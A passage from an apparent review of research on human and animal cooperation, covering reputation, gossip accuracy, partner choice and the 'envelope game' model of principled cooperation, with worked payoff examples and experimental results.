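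The setting strongly favored opportunists, who always knew when their choices were off the record. Players could not choose their partners or find out who had been generous in private, so nobody could earn extra trust for it. The players also sorted themselves into types, and most of the lower earners were not especially scrupulous, since 21 of the 37 who were not strongly strategic still helped somewhat more when their score was public. The result suggests that scrupulous people will not be rewarded for what they do unseen when others have only a record of their visible acts. It is little evidence of how they fare when others can learn about their character.

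There is little other evidence on whether people benefit from good conduct. In another experiment from 2002, Milinski and colleagues found that players rewarded those who had donated to UNICEF. Claus Wedekind and Victoria Braithwaite reported in the same year that generous players did well in a later prisoner's dilemma. But cooperative people may have cooperated in both games, so the result does not show that their reputation helped them.

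### Visibility outside the laboratory

*Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment* (Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of visibility with Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. The company wanted customers to let it turn down their air conditioners remotely when high demand threatened to cause a blackout. Volunteers put up with some discomfort, and everyone on the grid benefited.

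The researchers put up sign-up sheets in shared areas of 15 housing developments, usually next to the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and apartment number, and others asked only for a code that neighbors could not link to a person. Among 1,408 residents, 3.0% signed up when the sheet was anonymous and 8.8% when it showed their names.

The company had previously relied on a $25 payment, which increased sign-ups by only about 0.9 percentage points. Yoeli and colleagues estimate that the company would have had to pay $174 to match the effect of showing names. In their abstract, they say that showing names had over four times the effect of the $25 payment, but in their results they say it had over seven times the effect.

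If people sign up to protect their reputation, visibility should matter most to those who will have many more dealings with their neighbors. Showing names raised sign-ups from 2.4% to 9.9% among homeowners, but only from 4.5% to 5.9% among renters, who move more often. The increase among renters could be due to chance. The effect was also larger in apartment buildings (4.8% to 11.4%) than in houses (2.4% to 3.8%). But the sign-up sheets in apartment buildings tended to be in more conspicuous places, so it is hard to tell how much of the larger effect there comes from closer contact between neighbors.

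Another 1,005 residents received materials that did not present the scheme as a contribution to the public good. For them, showing names raised the sign-up rate only from 6.1% to 8.6%. Yoeli and colleagues argue that people risk their neighbors' disapproval only when they fail to do something the neighbors regard as public-spirited. That may be right, but sign-up rates with names showing were almost the same in both groups, while anonymous sign-ups were twice as high without the appeal to the public good. The evidence that the appeal changed the effect of showing names was also statistically weak.

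Even a hint that someone might ask about their behavior can influence what people do. In 2016, Todd Rogers, John Ternovski and Yoeli reported an experiment with 770,946 people who received letters encouraging them to vote. Some of the letters added that the sender might call after the election to ask about their voting experience. This line raised turnout by more than a typical letter of this kind does.

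A public record gives people a reason to behave well only if others act on it. In a laboratory experiment in the United States, contributions to a public good were high when players could respond to one another's contributions in separate prisoner's dilemma games. The same experiment with students in Romania showed no such benefit. Yoeli and colleagues explain that the Romanian players did not penalize those who contributed little.

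In a 2006 study of something closer to ordinary cheating, the economist John List sent buyers to sports-card dealers. The buyers offered different prices for cards whose quality they could not easily judge, and the dealers decided what to hand over. In laboratory games, dealers responded to generous offers with better quality. In the actual marketplace, it was mostly local dealers, who could expect to see their customers again, who did this. Dealers from elsewhere did it much less. List concluded that much of what looked like fairness was concern for reputation.

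The field experiments are good evidence that people care about being seen to behave well, but not that they benefit from it. Yoeli and colleagues, for example, did not follow the volunteers to find out whether their neighbors treated them any better.

### Why victims may not report cheats

In the helping games, the computer kept everyone's record. Without such a system, somebody has to tell others about a cheat, and the victim often has little reason to. A customer who has decided not to rehire a dishonest plumber gains nothing by warning the next customer. If the warning takes time or money, a purely self-interested victim will keep quiet.

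Kamei and Putterman (2015), in *Reputation Transmission without Benefit to the Reporter*, tested whether people report cheats when they gain nothing by it. In the main part of the experiment, 152 students at the University of Michigan each played two prisoner's dilemma games with different strangers. They chose at the start whether to cooperate in both games or defect in both. After the first game, each player could report what their partner had done. The partner's next opponent would receive the report and could change their own choice. A report cost $1, 50 cents, 5 cents or nothing, depending on the version of the experiment. Reporters could not benefit because they would never meet the same partner again.

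Almost 90% of cooperators who had met a defector reported it when reporting was free, compared with 58.6% when they had to pay. The exact price made no clear difference, with between 45% and 65% of these cooperators willing to pay.

People were much less willing to pay to report anything else. Only 16.6% of defectors paid to report another defector, 8.8% of cooperators paid to report another cooperator, and no defector paid to report a cooperator. When reporting is costly, bad conduct is much more likely to become known than good conduct, so an honest agent may avoid a bad reputation without ever gaining a good one.

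Anger may explain some of the reporting. In an additional session, Kamei and Putterman asked players to decide in advance whether they would pay 50 cents to report a defector, and only 2 of 11 cooperators said yes. When players made the same decision after a partner had defected on them, 6 of 9 paid. The samples are small, but the difference is statistically significant.

The threat of being reported was too weak to make cooperation profitable. Defecting gained a player $1 in each game, or $2 in all. A defector whose next partner received a warning stood to lose $6, but only if that partner would otherwise have cooperated. If 55% of players cooperate, which is typical of the experiment, about 40% of defectors would be reported at the rates above, because defectors seldom report one another. The expected loss is then 0.40 × 0.55 × $6, or about $1.30, which is less than the $2 gained. Kamei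 and Putterman's fuller calculation also shows that cooperation was not profitable at the actual reporting rates in any version where reports cost money.

Many people still cooperated, partly because they expected more cooperation and reporting than there was. If their beliefs had been right, between 40% and 65% of cooperators would have earned more by cooperating than by defecting, with the exact share depending on how they thought others would respond to a report. Kamei and Putterman suggest that the rest had other motives, such as a dislike of earning more than a partner who has cooperated.

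### How honest gossip is

The computer in Kamei and Putterman's experiment passed on every report accurately. People who gossip can lie, and may have reason to if they are competing with the people they talk about. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, Giardini, Vilone and colleagues (2021) let participants lie when they gossiped.

The participants were 160 students at the University of Valencia, in sessions of 16. Players first spent ten rounds contributing to a common pot in groups of four, then had five minutes to message one another about who had cooperated. They repeated both stages in new groups. Two randomly selected leaders then picked teams for a final, more lucrative round, which made a good reputation useful. In half of the sessions, only the team that contributed more was paid for that round.

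Players built messages from fixed phrases. Each message began with "I know that" or "Someone told me that" and ended with a statement that a named player did or did not cooperate. The researchers could compare each message with what its sender had seen or heard. They counted a first-hand message as truthful if it matched whether the named player had contributed more or less than the rest of the group.

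Of the messages that claimed first-hand knowledge, 62.1% were truthful, 21.8% were false, and the remaining 16% came from senders who had never played with the person in question. Second-hand messages were less reliable. In 56.4% of them, senders accurately passed on what they had last heard. In 39.0% they reversed it, and in the rest they had heard nothing. Attributing a claim to somebody else makes it harder to hold the speaker responsible, and Giardini and colleagues had predicted that people would attribute claims to others more often when lying.

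At these rates, gossip loses most of its value after one retelling. Excluding messages with no basis at all, first-hand claims were right about 74% of the time, and people who repeated a claim kept its content about 59% of the time. If the two kinds of distortion are independent, a claim passed through one intermediary is right only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, observers misread only 5% of what they saw, yet private disagreement was enough to make most of the leading eight rules fail.

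Cooperators sent more honest messages than defectors, especially when the final teams were competing. Giardini and colleagues had expected this, because cooperators have made sacrifices to earn good reputations and lose the benefit if nobody can trust what people say, while defectors gain from the confusion. A listener who already knows who the cooperators are can therefore learn more from gossip than the average figures suggest. Earlier experiments also give some reason for optimism. In one that Giardini and colleagues cite, competition made lies twice as common but had no notable effect on how much people trusted one another.

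## How being chosen as a partner repays good conduct

In the helping games, people had to give up money to reward someone with a good record. Elsewhere, the reward is often just more business. A builder with a good reputation gets more contracts, and her customers sacrifice nothing by hiring her because they expect a better job. Biologists use the term "partner choice" for the freedom to select, refuse or leave those one deals with.

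### Biological markets

Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein brought the idea of markets into the study of cooperation in the early 1990s. Until then, most biologists modelled pairs of agents that could not leave each other, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Biological trade and markets*, Hammerstein and Noë (2016) argue that almost half a century of research has found few convincing examples in animals of cooperation based on repetition alone, while the evidence for partner choice has grown steadily. They are judging their own theory, but the examples they cite come from many species.

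An exchange that would benefit both sides may still not happen. A shopper who would gain by buying a farmer's cherries will walk past if the next stall has a better offer.

An agent that cannot leave a cheat has to withhold help or punish it, and either response harms the agent too. While the two are feuding, neither gets the benefits of cooperation. Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022) point out in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates* that this loss is larger when better partners are available, because the agent could be spending time with them instead of reforming the cheat. Under image scoring, refusing to help a cheat even damages the agent's own record.

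Choosing a good partner is in the chooser's own interest. With the payoffs used so far (b = 3, c = 1), an honest agent earns 2 a round with an honest partner and loses 1 a round with a cheat. If it can tell the two apart, it earns 3 more a round by picking the honest one. The partner it picks earns 2 a round instead of the 0 it would earn alone. Because the chooser gives nothing up by rewarding good conduct, theorists do not have to explain why it would do so.

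Partner choice also punishes cheats. Hammerstein and Noë note that losing a partner hurts an agent much as it would if the partner stayed and defected. They therefore see partner choice as an extension of the older models rather than a rival.

Partner choice requires neither a judgement of character nor a brain. The Hawaiian bobtail squid feeds luminous bacteria, whose light hides its silhouette from animals below. It expels 90–95% of the bacteria every day and somehow gets rid of those that don't produce light. Yucca plants depend on moths for pollination, but the moths' larvae eat the plants' seeds. When a moth lays too many eggs in a flower, the plant aborts the flower.

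Some choosers avoid being cheated by picking partners that are in no position to cheat, so they have no reason to offer more to partners that would refuse to cheat if they could. Established males of the lazuli bunting, a North American songbird, let young males settle beside them on good territory. In return, the established males father some of the chicks that the young males raise. A young male might also mate with his established neighbor's female, but according to Hammerstein and Noë, established males accept only the dullest-looking young males, which the females are almost certain to ignore.

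### How choosiness and cooperativeness evolve together

Being selective is worthwhile only if some partners are better than others, and good partners are rewarded only if others are selective. McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008), in *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, used simulations to study how the two traits could evolve together. As Bownds (2008) explains in *Coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, each simulated individual inherits a level of cooperativeness and a minimum level that it will accept from a partner. Both levels are fixed, so unlike a tit-for-tat player, the individual does not adjust its conduct to its partner's.

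In *Choosiness for Cooperation*, Yam explains that after each round, the partners collect payoffs that depend on how much effort both have made. Each does best if the other does most of the work. They can then stay together or separate and be paired with new partners at random. Individuals whose partners keep leaving them bear higher costs than those who stay together.

Suppose cooperation is low at first, but some individuals do slightly more than others. Individuals that leave their least helpful partners end up with better ones on average, so choosiness spreads. Those that do a little more then keep their partners for longer, so cooperativeness spreads too. As the available partners improve, individuals benefit from being even choosier. This can lead to competitive altruism, in which individuals try to be more generous than their rivals so that they are chosen. Yam reports that choosiness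 and cooperativeness rise together when individuals live for many rounds, which gives them time to gain more from a better partner than they lost in finding one.

Partner choice depends on variation among partners. Suppose an individual has ten rounds left, its partner is worth 1 a round, and finding another takes one round. If new partners are worth 2 on average, staying yields 10 and leaving yields 9 × 2 = 18. If every partner is worth 1, leaving yields only 9, and a choosy individual does worse than a tolerant one. Choice therefore tends to undermine itself, because once selective agents have driven out poor partners, those left differ little unless mutation or new arrivals keep supplying worse ones. Similarly, Nowak and Sigmund's discriminators had no advantage over unconditional helpers once the defectors were gone.

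Finding a new partner must also be quick. If it takes five rounds instead of one, leaving yields 5 × 2 = 10, the same as staying. If it takes longer, the individual does better to stay.

Agents looking for a new partner may also be less cooperative than average, because more cooperative individuals spend more of their time in partnerships. A review of work by Geoffroy, Baumard and André makes this point in PCI Evol Biol, a service through which scientists evaluate preprints. Suppose that 90 of 100 agents are honest and 80 of those have partners. If all ten cheats are looking, they make up half of the 20 available agents but only a tenth of the population. An agent in a mediocre partnership therefore has good reason to stay.

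Geoffroy and colleagues argue that generosity does not escalate indefinitely because partner choice can select against inefficient cooperation if individuals adjust their choices to circumstances. This limits how generous agents have to be to keep their partners.

### Why easy search also helps cheats

In McNamara and colleagues' model, easy search makes it easier to leave a poor partner. But it also makes it easier for a cheat to find its next victim. Suppose two honest agents each earn 2 a round for as long as they stay together. A cheat earns 3 in its first round with an honest partner, who then leaves. The cheat spends s rounds searching, during which it earns 0, and repeats the trick. It earns 3 every 1 + s rounds, so cheating pays when

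3/(1 + s) > 2, which simplifies to s < 0.5.

If finding a new victim takes a full round on average, the cheat earns 1.5 a round, less than an honest agent. If it takes a quarter of a round, the cheat earns 2.4. If it takes no time, the cheat earns 3 every round and loses nothing when its former partners leave.

In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024) model players who can leave a partner after any round and immediately find a new one who knows nothing about them. Earlier theorists had shown that under these conditions, universal cooperation from the first round cannot be an equilibrium, because a player who defected and then left each partner would do better than everyone else.

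One remedy is to make newcomers wait. If partners begin with a round in which neither helps, a cheat must go through that round each time it changes partners. Suppose that chance events end one partnership in ten after each round. Honest players then spend a tenth of their time in opening rounds and earn 1.8 a round on average instead of 2. A cheat that waits out the opening round, defects in the next and leaves earns only about 1.4. When partnerships are more likely to break up by chance, the waiting period may have to be longer. Scrupulous agents also lose out by waiting, because strangers cannot tell that the precaution is unnecessary with them.

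The option to leave still helped cooperation overall. Graser and colleagues ran simulations with and without this option, letting strategies mutate freely. Cooperation was at least as high with the option for every combination of payoffs and breakup rates they tried, and 42% higher on average. They warn that this figure depends on the range of payoffs they included. The gain comes partly from dependable players staying together, which means they meet one another more often than they would if pairing were random.

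The option to leave also creates a new way out of universal defection. In a population where everyone defects, a strategy that defects and then leaves does no worse than one that defects and stays. If the leavers take over by chance, a player that stays after the first round can recognize another of its kind, because any other partner would have left. The two can then start to cooperate.

Leaving partners who cheat does not necessarily eliminate cheats. As its title indicates, *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* describes a model in which cooperators and defectors both persist.

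If potential partners can learn of a cheat's record, only the cheat has to search longer for a partner. Suppose it can approach one honest stranger per round, who knows about its past with probability q and, if so, turns it away. The cheat earns 3(1 − q) a round, so it does worse than an honest agent when q is more than one third. Nowak and Sigmund derived the same condition, q > c/b, for image scoring, but here the agents that refuse the cheat are protecting themselves.

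Roberts combined partner choice with indirect reciprocity in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2015). His simulated agents had image scores, and some sought out recipients with positive scores while others accepted whoever they met. The choosy strategies settled at about half of the population. Cooperation averaged about 88%, though defectors occasionally invaded.

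### What partner choice does to unseen help

Partner choice can make agents behave better in public and worse in private. In *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, Barclay (2025) explains this with a model in which an agent's partner gets into trouble. The agent can give something up to make the partner more likely to survive or otherwise remain available. Even if nobody sees the help, the agent may benefit because the partnership can continue.

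Suppose an agent's partner would provide 10 units of benefit over the expected remainder of the partnership. Without help, the partner has an 80% chance of remaining available. Helping raises this to 95% but takes 1 unit of benefit from the agent. If the partner is irreplaceable, the help is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units to the agent, so the agent gains by helping even when nobody sees it. But if the agent has a 50% chance of finding an equally good replacement, the value of helping halves to 0.75 units. This is less than the 1 unit the agent gives up, so a self-interested agent that nobody is watching will not help.

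Being able to switch partners makes helping less valuable in private but slightly more valuable when others are watching. Suppose neither the partner nor the potential replacement would cooperate with an agent that refused to help. Helping then preserves future dealings worth 9.5 if no replacement is available and 9.75 if the agent has an even chance of finding one.

Barclay finds that partner choice nearly always reduces unseen help, but that its effect on visible help depends on how harshly observers judge a refusal. If they hardly care, being able to replace a partner can reduce visible help too. Being watched always makes helping more worthwhile in the model, so the effect of choice needs to be separated from that of observation.

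This puts an agent whose principles forbid it to abandon a partner in difficulty at a disadvantage. In the example, it loses 0.25 each time it provides unseen help, while an opportunist leaves to limit its losses. Choosers would benefit from telling these agents apart, and Barclay suggests that they might do so by looking at how an agent's other partners are doing. If those partners are in better condition than the agent's visible help can explain, it may be helping them in private, or at least not harming them. Nobody would have to witness the individual acts, but the idea still needs testing.

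### Cleaner fish, monkeys and chimpanzees

Cleaner fish of the genus *Labroides* live on coral reefs and remove parasites and dead skin from other fish, known as clients. They sometimes cheat by biting off more than that. Some clients range widely enough to visit several cleaners, while others can reach only one. Hammerstein and Noë report Redouan Bshary's finding that clients with a choice got better service than those without.

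Comparing mobile and local clients can't rule out that some other difference between them explains the service they get. Bshary and Grutter followed up with experiments, and in 2005 they attributed the cleaners' cooperation to both punishment and partner switching. The market on the reef therefore seems to discipline cleaners, but it rewards only good treatment of clients that can leave. A cleaner would gain nothing extra from its captive clients by treating them equally well.

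Partner choice can also change what a partner receives when nobody is cheating. In an experiment with wild vervet monkeys, Cécile Fruteau and colleagues enabled a low-ranking female to provide food for her group, and other monkeys groomed her in return. When the researchers enabled a second female to provide food as well, the first became easier to replace and received significantly less grooming, though she was no less honest than before.

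*Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024) tests more directly whether animals compete to be chosen, using seven chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers to share something and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Here, each proposer had eight grapes and used a stick to push some towards the responder. In half the sessions, two proposers made competing offers and the responder could accept only one. In the other half, there was only one proposer at a time.

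Responders took the larger of two competing offers 88% of the time. Competing proposers had a 57% chance of offering more in their last trial of a session than in their first, compared with 37% for proposers without a rival. Competing proposers were also more likely to raise their next offer after a refusal than after an acceptance.

But competition did not make the offers more generous overall. Proposers with a rival started at 2.3 grapes, compared with 3.5 for those without one, and their increases made up only some of the difference. Halfway through the study, the average offer was about 2.5 grapes with a rival and 3 without one.

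Much of the increase could have come from chimpanzees trying something else after a refusal, without thinking about their rival. To check this, Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues looked at trials in which the second proposer could see the first offer before making its own. By the final session, second proposers that had just been refused outbid offers of up to four grapes more often than a simple preference for small offers would predict. They were much less willing to outbid an offer of five, when doing so would have left them with two grapes at most.

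This suggests that some chimpanzees took their rival's offer into account. It is weaker evidence that they compete for a good reputation, because the responder could choose between the two piles of grapes without knowing anything about the individuals who offered them. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues acknowledge that their game can also be read as ordinary bargaining, and that other chimpanzees might behave differently.

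### People competing to be chosen

In 2007, Pat Barclay and Robb Willer tested whether people give more when someone will choose between them. According to Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues' account, adults played a cooperative game in pairs, and each person could donate up to $10. One member of each pair then played again with a third person. In two versions of the experiment, that member was picked at random, and the third person knew what each had donated in only one of these versions. In the last version, the third person knew the donations and chose whom to play with. People donated the most in this version.

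Karolina Sylwester and Gilbert Roberts found that people became more generous when others could choose them as partners than when others merely observed them. Herrmann and colleagues later found that eight-year-olds shared more if they knew that someone might choose them for another game, but five-year-olds did not.

Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022) did not find the same effect in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*. They recruited 2,253 people online. Some decided whether to split 50 cents equally with a passive recipient or keep 45 cents. Others, the third parties, had 50 cents of their own and could spend up to 45 cents in response to an unfair split, either to help the victim or to punish the person who had been unfair, depending on their group.

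One of each pair of third parties then played a trust game with a bystander. The bystander had 30 cents to invest, the experimenters tripled whatever the bystander sent, and the third party decided how much, if any, to return. As in Barclay and Willer's experiment, the bystander either knew nothing, knew how the third parties had behaved, or knew this and could choose between them.

Third parties spent about 5 cents more when the bystander would know what they had done, and about 8 cents more when the bystander could also choose. The extra 3 cents could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

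Batistoni and colleagues suggest that being chosen was not valuable enough. In the earlier experiments by Barclay and Willer and by Sylwester and Roberts, a chosen player received a new sum of money. In the trust game, the bystander might send nothing, and even if the bystander sent money, a player who intended to return half of it had less to gain.

The payoffs suggest that uncertainty mattered more than the size of the reward. Bystanders sent an average of 18 cents, which tripled to 54, and third parties returned about a third of what they received. A typical third party therefore kept about 36 cents, more than twice the average of 16 cents that people spent on helping. Players could not know this in advance, and about a third of them misunderstood some aspect of the incentives, though excluding those players did not change the result. The study also does not show that choice has no effect,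 because a 3-cent increase from choice would be more than half as large as the effect of observation.

When two helpers had given different amounts, the bystanders chose the more generous one in 63 of 65 cases. When two punishers had spent different amounts, they chose the one who had spent more in only 36 of 56. These choices made sense because people who had spent more on helping or punishing also returned a larger share in the trust game, where nothing obliged them to return any. People who spent nothing on helping were less trustworthy than those who spent nothing on punishing, so bystanders were right to pay more attention to helping than to punishing.

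How easily people can change partners in everyday life may affect how they behave towards strangers. Arai and colleagues had 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan play a trust game in which investors could punish receivers. In both countries, people who thought that those around them had many opportunities to form new relationships reciprocated more and punished less. This fits the idea that being an attractive partner works better than being a feared one when people can leave. But the researchers did not assign people to these social environments, and when they varied a hint about switching partners, it had no comparable effect. The difference could therefore have other causes.

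### Choosing for wealth as well as honesty

A good partner needs to have something to offer. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (Stallen, Snijder and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when some people have much more to offer than others. The 336 participants played in groups of eight for 24 rounds. In each round, players formed pairs and decided how much of their money to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied each contribution and divided the result equally between the two players.

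The computer gave each player an endowment of either 75 or 25 units per round and multiplied their contributions by either 1.7 or 1.3. In half the groups, it assigned partners so that everyone played equally often with each type. In the other half, players ranked the types they wanted to play with, and the computer followed these rankings where possible when matching them.

A rich and productive player who contributed everything gave their partner 75 × 1.7 / 2, or about 64 units. A poor and unproductive player who contributed everything gave only 25 × 1.3 / 2, or about 16, which the rich player could match by contributing just over a quarter of their endowment. A chooser interested only in money would therefore prefer a rich, productive partner who was fairly selfish to a poor, unproductive one who contributed everything.

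Players who were both rich and productive were the first choice 65% of the time, and they spent 73% of rounds with one another. Players with neither advantage spent 67% of rounds with others like themselves, although they ranked their own type first in only 17% of rounds. People also cooperated less with them, contributing about 51% of their endowment, compared with 71% when paired with the rich and productive.

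The table shows how the earnings from the shared pots were distributed. The Gini index measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when a few people have everything.

| | Assigned partners | Chosen partners |
|---|---|---|
| **Share going to rich, productive players** | 33.6% | 51.8% |
| **Share going to poor, unproductive players** | 20.2% | 9.0% |
| **Gini index** | 0.24 | 0.44 |

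Contributions stayed higher when players could choose their partners, but Stallen and colleagues found no clear difference in the population's total earnings. Partner choice mainly shifted earnings from the players with the least to those with the most.

Choosers in this experiment could see individuals' endowment and productivity but not how they had behaved, so a poor player who always contributed could not stand out. Stallen and colleagues suspect that a visible record might partly make up for a lack of resources, but they did not test this. Kawamura and Barclay reported in 2025 that people choose partners for wealth or generosity depending on which varies more. If so, honesty may bring little advantage in a community where nearly everyone appears honest, because choosers will choose by wealth instead.

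A scrupulous agent can lose a partner to a rival that has more to offer, even if the rival is known to cheat a little. The disadvantage can also grow over time, because an agent that gives up profitable cheating has less to invest, which makes it less attractive if choosers favor partners with more resources.

### Whether partner choice shaped human fairness

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber proposed in 2013 that humans have a sense of fairness because their ancestors competed to be chosen as partners. Someone who demanded too much would lose partners to people who demanded less, while anyone accepting too little would do better to leave. Over many generations, this would favor people who shared the benefits of cooperation in a way both sides found acceptable.

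In a simple example, two people can produce 4 units a round together, and one of them proposes how to divide the units. The other has ten rounds left and could spend one round finding a partner who shares equally. Leaving would yield 9 × 2 = 18 units, so this person should refuse anything below 1.8 a round. The proposer can keep up to 2.2, but only because searching takes time. If the search took five rounds, the other person would do equally well accepting 1 a round, and the proposer could keep 3.

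The argument depends on people having similar alternatives. If the best alternative were worth only 1 a round, the proposer would not have to offer more than 0.9, even if the search were quick. Stallen and colleagues' experiment shows that alternatives readily become unequal when people bring different resources. Debove, Baumard and André partly answered this objection in 2015 with a model in which equal division evolves between partners of unequal strength. But the weaker partners in their model can contribute as much as the stronger ones, whereas the poor players in the experiment could not.

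How much choice of partners early humans had is also uncertain. Arai and colleagues argue that hunter-gatherers seldom depended on a single partner, since they could usually forage alone or cooperate with relatives. But the supply of partners was limited. Bands ranged from about 25 to as many as 500 people, and their size could change with the seasons. These conditions would have allowed some competition between partners, though less than the simplest market models assume.

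Other researchers explain fairness by competition between groups, in which groups with cooperative norms outlast those without them. Raihani and Bshary question some of the evidence for this. Cooperation varies about as much between communities within a single culture as researchers had found between cultures, so the differences may reflect local conditions rather than norms. This weakens the case for group competition but does not show that partner choice explains fairness.

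Theories based on partner choice have the most trouble explaining why people are sometimes fair when nobody can choose or reject them, as in the anonymous dictator game. Baumard and colleagues argue that the most reliable way to seem fair is to be fair, since opportunists make mistakes. The strength of this argument depends on how much a cheat loses by being caught. Where partners are easy to replace, the cheat only has to search briefly for a new one, unless word reaches that partner first. The ease of finding new partners, which protects people from unfair offers, can therefore also reduce the penalty for being unfair.

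## Why people trust those who refuse on principle

People tend to think better of a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper than of one who first asks how many pages it has. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) uses this example to explain why people care about how others make decisions as well as what they do. Both colleagues may end up doing the work, so their records would be identical. But the one who asks has shown that the length matters, and might turn down a longer paper.

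The biologist Robert Trivers made a similar point in 1971. He warned against trusting someone who makes amends for a misdeed out of calculation, because the same calculation may lead such an opportunist to cheat when they are unlikely to be caught. If others can see how an agent reaches its decisions, they may be able to favor a scrupulous agent over an opportunist with an equally good record.

### The envelope game

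Hoffman and colleagues model this with a repeated game between two players. In each round, player 1 receives a sealed envelope containing the amount she could gain by defecting. This temptation is low with probability p and high otherwise. She decides whether to open the envelope, and then whether to cooperate or defect. Her partner sees both decisions and then ends or continues the relationship. If he continues, there is another round with probability w.

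When player 1 cooperates, she gets a and her partner gets b. When she defects, she gets L if the temptation is low and H if it is high, and her partner gets d, which is a loss. Both L and H are larger than a, so defecting always earns her more in the current round. The model also assumes that defection does so much harm that the partner would rather not deal with someone who cooperates only when the temptation is low. This means that pb + (1 − p)d < 0, where p is the probability that the temptation is low.

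Suppose a = 1, b = 1, d = −12, L = 2, H = 10, p = 0.9 and w = 0.8. A player who cooperates only when the temptation is low gives her partner an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.3 per round. If both players keep the relationship going, they can expect 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds, so lasting cooperation is worth 5 to each. The table shows each player's expected total earnings, with player 1's first.

| Player 1 | Partner leaves if she looks or defects | Partner leaves only if she defects | Partner always leaves |
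|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates without looking** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| **Looks, but always cooperates** | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| **Looks, and cooperates only if the temptation is low** | 1.9, −0.3 | 6.8, −1.1 | 1.9, −0.3 |
| **Always defects** | 2.8, −12 | 2.8, −12 | 2.8, −12 |

If the partner objects only to defection, player 1 can look for free. When she finds a temptation of 2, she does better to cooperate and keep a relationship worth 5. When she finds a temptation of 10, she does better to take it. Cooperating after looking is therefore stable only if the relationship is worth at least as much as the highest temptation:

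a/(1 − w) ≥ H

With these payoffs, 5 is less than 10, so the condition fails.

If the partner also leaves when she looks, opening the envelope ends the relationship whatever she does next. Once she has looked she may as well defect, which earns her the average temptation, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. Cooperating without looking is stable if the relationship is worth at least that much:

a/(1 − w) ≥ pL + (1 − p)H

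Since 5 is more than 2.8, player 1 does best to leave the envelope sealed. With the other payoffs unchanged, cooperating without looking is stable only if w is at least 0.64, whereas cooperating after looking requires a w of at least 0.9. Between those values, only cooperation without looking can be stable.

Player 1 gives up some gains for her partner's trust. In one round out of ten, the envelope contains a temptation worth twice as much as the whole relationship, and she passes it up without knowing. She still comes out ahead because she would otherwise lose the relationship. But if the high temptation were 40 instead of 10, the average temptation would be 5.8, more than the relationship is worth, and she would do better to defect. The model can therefore explain principles that benefit the agent on average, but an agent who refused to cheat even when the average temptation exceeded the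 value of the relationship would lose by it.

Firmness also earns no special reward in the model. A player who opens the envelope, finds the 10 and cooperates anyway earns only 1 if her partner leaves because she looked. Her partner cannot tell that she would have resisted every temptation.

Universal distrust is stable too. If the partner always leaves after the first round, player 1 earns 2.8 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If player 1 always defects, the partner has no reason to stay. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations that started with random mixtures of strategies. Some ended up in this state, and others settled on cooperation without looking. When the relationship was worth more than the highest temptation, some populations settled on a mixture of players who looked and players who did not, all of whom cooperated.

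### Why a partner should object to looking

Opening the envelope does not itself harm player 1's partner, who loses only if she defects. But Hoffman and colleagues argue that if there is even a small chance of her looking, he does better to take notice, because looking suggests that she will defect when the temptation is high. They prove that ending a profitable relationship can be in his interest once she has looked, so she has reason to take his threat to leave seriously.

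Not looking can remain player 1's best strategy even if some partners leave only when she defects, not when she looks. With the payoffs above, this holds as long as at least 37% of partners leave when she looks. If fewer do, she can earn more than 5 on average by looking and defecting only when the temptation is large. The stricter partners therefore protect the less strict ones, as discriminators protect others in the image-scoring model.

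The partner also has to notice when player 1 looks. Hoffman and colleagues argue that people often reveal that they are weighing up costs by asking questions or taking longer to decide. Deliberation can also raise the heart rate and widen the pupils. In the example, the partner needs to notice only 14% of looks for not looking to remain the better strategy. But an opportunist who could always hide her calculations would earn 6.8 instead of 5, and not looking would no longer be an advantage.

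The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that emotions such as love make people trustworthy because others can see that the emotion commits them. Critics objected that someone could be in love today and leave tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues assume only that people cannot calculate the costs of a relationship while appearing not to. They think this is more realistic because it does not require love to bind anyone in future, but they admit that nobody has yet shown that their assumption holds for love.

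In one variation of the game, opening the envelope tells player 1 how likely the relationship is to continue. A player who cooperates without looking has not checked whether anyone will be able to repay her. She closely resembles a scrupulous agent, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest this explains why people cooperate in anonymous one-shot games. If they are right, people should give more credit to someone who cooperated when she thought nobody could repay her than to someone who knew she could be repaid. They cite a 2011 experiment by Lin and Ong, in which people cooperated more with those who had helped a third party without expecting repayment.

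Christian Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak also published a version of the game without repetition, in which the partner can decide whether to deal with someone based on whether they looked. Suppose, for illustration, that cooperating earns player 1 a payoff of 1, and that defecting earns her nothing nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time. Defecting then earns 0.5 on average, so she does best to cooperate if she has not looked. If she has looked, she will defect whenever she finds a 5. A partner who gains 1 when she cooperates and loses 12 when she defects should therefore deal with her only if she has not looked.

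This works without future interactions because cooperating earns more on average. In the donation game, however, refusing always earns more than helping, so a self-interested player would refuse even without knowing the exact amount.

### When calculation does no harm

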